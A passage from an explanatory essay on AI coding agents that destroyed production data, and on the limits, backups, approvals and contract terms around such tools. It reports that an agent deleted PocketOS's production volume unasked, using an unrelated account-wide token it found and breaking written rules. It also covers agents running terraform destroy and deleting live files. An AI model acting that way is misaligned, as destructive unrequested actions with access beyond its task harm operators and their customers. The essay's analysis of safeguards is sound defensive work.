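2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the command-line program `curl` to send Railway a single deletion request. The token was valid for the whole account, so Railway carried out the request immediately and deleted the production volume.

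The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could delete data. PocketOS's backups on Railway seemed to have disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy it could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

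Railway later recovered the data, and both companies confirmed the recovery, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps its own off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane published his account before the recovery, so his description of the backups as lost is out of date, but the day of disruption did happen.

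Crane also quotes the agent's "confession" that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question. The command is much better evidence, and both companies published it.

### What would have prevented the loss

A narrow tool would have prevented the damage if the agent had no other way to run code. An agent that could only edit files and call, say, `restart_staging_service()` could not have sent its own request to Railway. But a coding agent usually has to run tests, and a test can open a network connection, so PocketOS would also have needed to restrict the network. Railway offers an MCP server with predefined tools and no tokens on the user's disk. An agent can still use a predefined tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for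 an agent to go rogue is too strong. Adding the server would not have prevented the damage either if the agent had kept its shell and could still find the old token.

A read-only database account would not have helped PocketOS, because the request went to the hosting company and never passed through the database's permissions. The hosting token needed the same kind of restriction. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, but Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or a single project and environment, and concedes that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Even a token for one environment might not have been enough. If Crane's token managed the live service's domains, it had to work in production, and only a limit on the type of operation would have stopped it from deleting the volume.

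The agent was already working in a separate test environment, but this didn't protect production because the agent could reach a token that also worked there. Running the agent on a machine with only staging credentials would have prevented the deletion.

A tested backup would have made the loss much smaller, though it would not have prevented the deletion. With a nightly copy stored at another company, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings and could have started restoring the rest at once. If it had tested its backups regularly, PocketOS would probably also have discovered that its newest usable copy was three months old.

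A delay before deletion would have been simpler than any of these. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. Railway extended the delay to the API within days of Crane's post. If the API had had that delay in April, PocketOS could have undone the agent's deletion, whatever tool the agent had used.

### Liability in the vendors' terms

Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a customer who lets the agent run code without review assumes "all risks", including data loss and system outages. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had turned this feature on. The terms also exclude lost profits and cap Cursor's total liability at six months of the customer's fees or $100, whichever is greater. For a customer paying $20 a month, the cap is $120. The cap would reach a tenth of a $5 million loss only if the customer paid more than $83,000 a month.

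Companies with a separate master agreement follow that instead, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better protection.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use the same cap. They make users responsible for all "Actions" that Claude takes on their behalf, and warn that these may not "operate as you intended". Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses from claims related to those actions, so a person whose agent damaged someone else's data might have to pay Anthropic's legal costs too. These terms apply to individuals and did not govern PocketOS, which used Claude through Cursor. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service* also make the customer responsible for all uses of the service.

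The hosting company's contracts follow the same pattern. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers liable for all uses of the access they receive and requires them to keep their own backups of anything they store. It isn't clear whether this agreement covered PocketOS. Railway's summary of its standard terms also lists caps on damages.

These contracts support the objection, and the vendor's share of a serious loss could be far below the tenth in the worked example. But software companies used similar caps long before agents existed. One argument for the caps is that customers control how they use the software and can protect themselves. PocketOS, for example, could have removed the token from the disk and kept better backups. That argument is weaker when an agent chooses the destructive command. Railway was also in a better position to prevent the loss, since its delay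 now protects every customer, including those who have never thought about the risk.

A vendor can also lose customers, a loss its contracts don't capture, so it has reasons to do more than it legally must. Railway recovered the data and changed its product after a very public complaint, and Tom's Hardware read its response as accepting some of the blame. A customer whose complaint goes unnoticed has less influence.

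The terms also leave out the people furthest from the decision to use the agent. The rental firms chose PocketOS but didn't choose its coding agent, and their customers had probably heard of neither. A contract between PocketOS and Cursor doesn't settle what the rental firms could claim, but they had lost a working day before anyone could discuss compensation.

### Limits outside the tool

Developers who favour general tools have a good reply. The agent's tool can accept any command if the environment makes the dangerous ones fail. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the shop could create an account with these rights:

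```
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, carriers TO support_agent;
```

If the agent now omits the `WHERE` clause in an update, the database returns a permission error and no row changes. The agent can still read both tables. Vercel's read-only schema gave d0 the same kind of protection. The protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment or on prompt instructions. Crane's project had written rules against destructive actions, and the agent violated them.

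A sandbox protects files in a similar way. If the agent works on a disposable copy of a project, and a person reviews its changes before they reach the original, a careless `rm` command destroys only the copy. The sandbox also has to keep out any access key that works on live systems, as Cloudflare's Code Mode does. A sandbox that contained PocketOS's token and allowed network access would not have prevented the deletion.

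A copy may also still be linked to the original files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to test repairs only on copies. The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations. When the agent cleaned out the test folder, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is less reliable than the PocketOS case, but the mechanism is credible. An operating-system rule that blocked changes outside the test folder would probably have prevented the deletion.

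The builder usually pays for these limits, which made up most of the shell's cost in the break-even model. A builder who bears little of the loss when the tool does damage has a reason to argue that limits can be placed outside the tool, and then not build them. Buyers should therefore ask which limits are on by default.

### When the agent has to change live data

The reply is weakest when the job itself requires the right to change live data. The shop can't give its refund agent a read-only account, and refunds in a sandbox would never reach the customers. The database can still narrow the agent's rights, but each step leaves some risk or gives up some flexibility:

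| Right given to the agent | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the `shipping_refunded` column | Changes to prices and addresses | One command marks every order as refunded |
| Add rows to a table of pending refunds | Changes to existing orders | The agent requests thousands of wrong refunds |
| Run one stored function, `refund_shipping(order_id)` | Refunds that break the shop's rules | The agent refunds an eligible order that nobody asked about |

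The last row also uses a narrow tool, but puts it in the database. The agent can still write SQL to find the late orders, but it can change data only through a function with built-in checks.

The harness could also run each update inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can cancel as a whole. It could then cancel any update that changes more than, say, 20 rows. This would catch the missing `WHERE` clause, but not 12 refunds to the wrong customers. The harness would have to stop the model from ending the transaction itself.

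Human approval is the usual safeguard for changes that can't be undone. It works when the person can see what the command will do, but Alexey Grigorev couldn't when Claude Code deleted his live course platform in February 2026. According to his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists everything it manages in a state file. He had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates. Fortune (2026) also traces the loss to this setup mistake.

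Grigorev stopped the process and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer. Claude unpacked them, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live platform. Claude then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than deleting the resources separately. Grigorev thought this was logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic snapshots.

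The same command would have been harmless with the other state file, so Grigorev could not have recognized the danger from the command alone. He needed to see the list of resources that Terraform was about to delete. Similarly, Railway's dashboard collects changes and shows them for review before applying them. Grigorev now has Claude prepare a plan, reviews it, and runs the commands himself. This is safer, but it gives up much of the convenience that makes people want an agent with a shell.

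Keeping the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform would also have limited the damage. Claude had advised him to do this, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explains that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command, because an account without permission to delete a database can't do so even with a command that nobody thought to forbid.

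Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database after 24 hours. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and every night a program restores one into a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He also turned on deletion protection, though he notes that someone can still switch it off from the command line. An agent with full rights could do the same, so its account should not have permission to change that setting.

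Tool makers can also remove dangerous commands. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) promotes a new version of the database toolkit Prisma that has no reset command. This prevents one kind of accident, but an agent with a shell and sufficient database permissions could still delete the tables with another program.

Delays and backups work well for data because a company can restore a deleted table. They don't work for a payment or an email to 10,000 customers, so the company needs to limit those actions in advance, for example by setting a maximum number of refunds a day.

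### Isolation or an approved catalogue

*Is Bash All You Need?*, a 2026 study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon, recommends bash alone where a company can isolate arbitrary code, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules require an approved catalogue of tools. It also suggests that office software could offer both as settings, along with direct tool calls, and that companies could compare the three on their own work under the same permissions and human review. The comparison would cover operational failures as well as cost and quality, which would help with the main gap in the study's own scores.

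The recommendation is sensible, but its value depends heavily on what counts as isolation. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, which many companies would have considered isolated enough. A stricter test is to list every key and file the agent's code can reach, assume the agent will run the most destructive command they allow, and ask whether the company could recover. PocketOS would have failed this test because of one forgotten token.

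An approved catalogue needs a similar check, since it may contain a function as broad as `execute_sql`. The shop could reasonably use a shell with a read-only copy of the orders to find late deliveries, and `refund_shipping` with a daily limit to pay the refunds. The software that runs `refund_shipping` would hold the payment key, and the shell would have no access to it.
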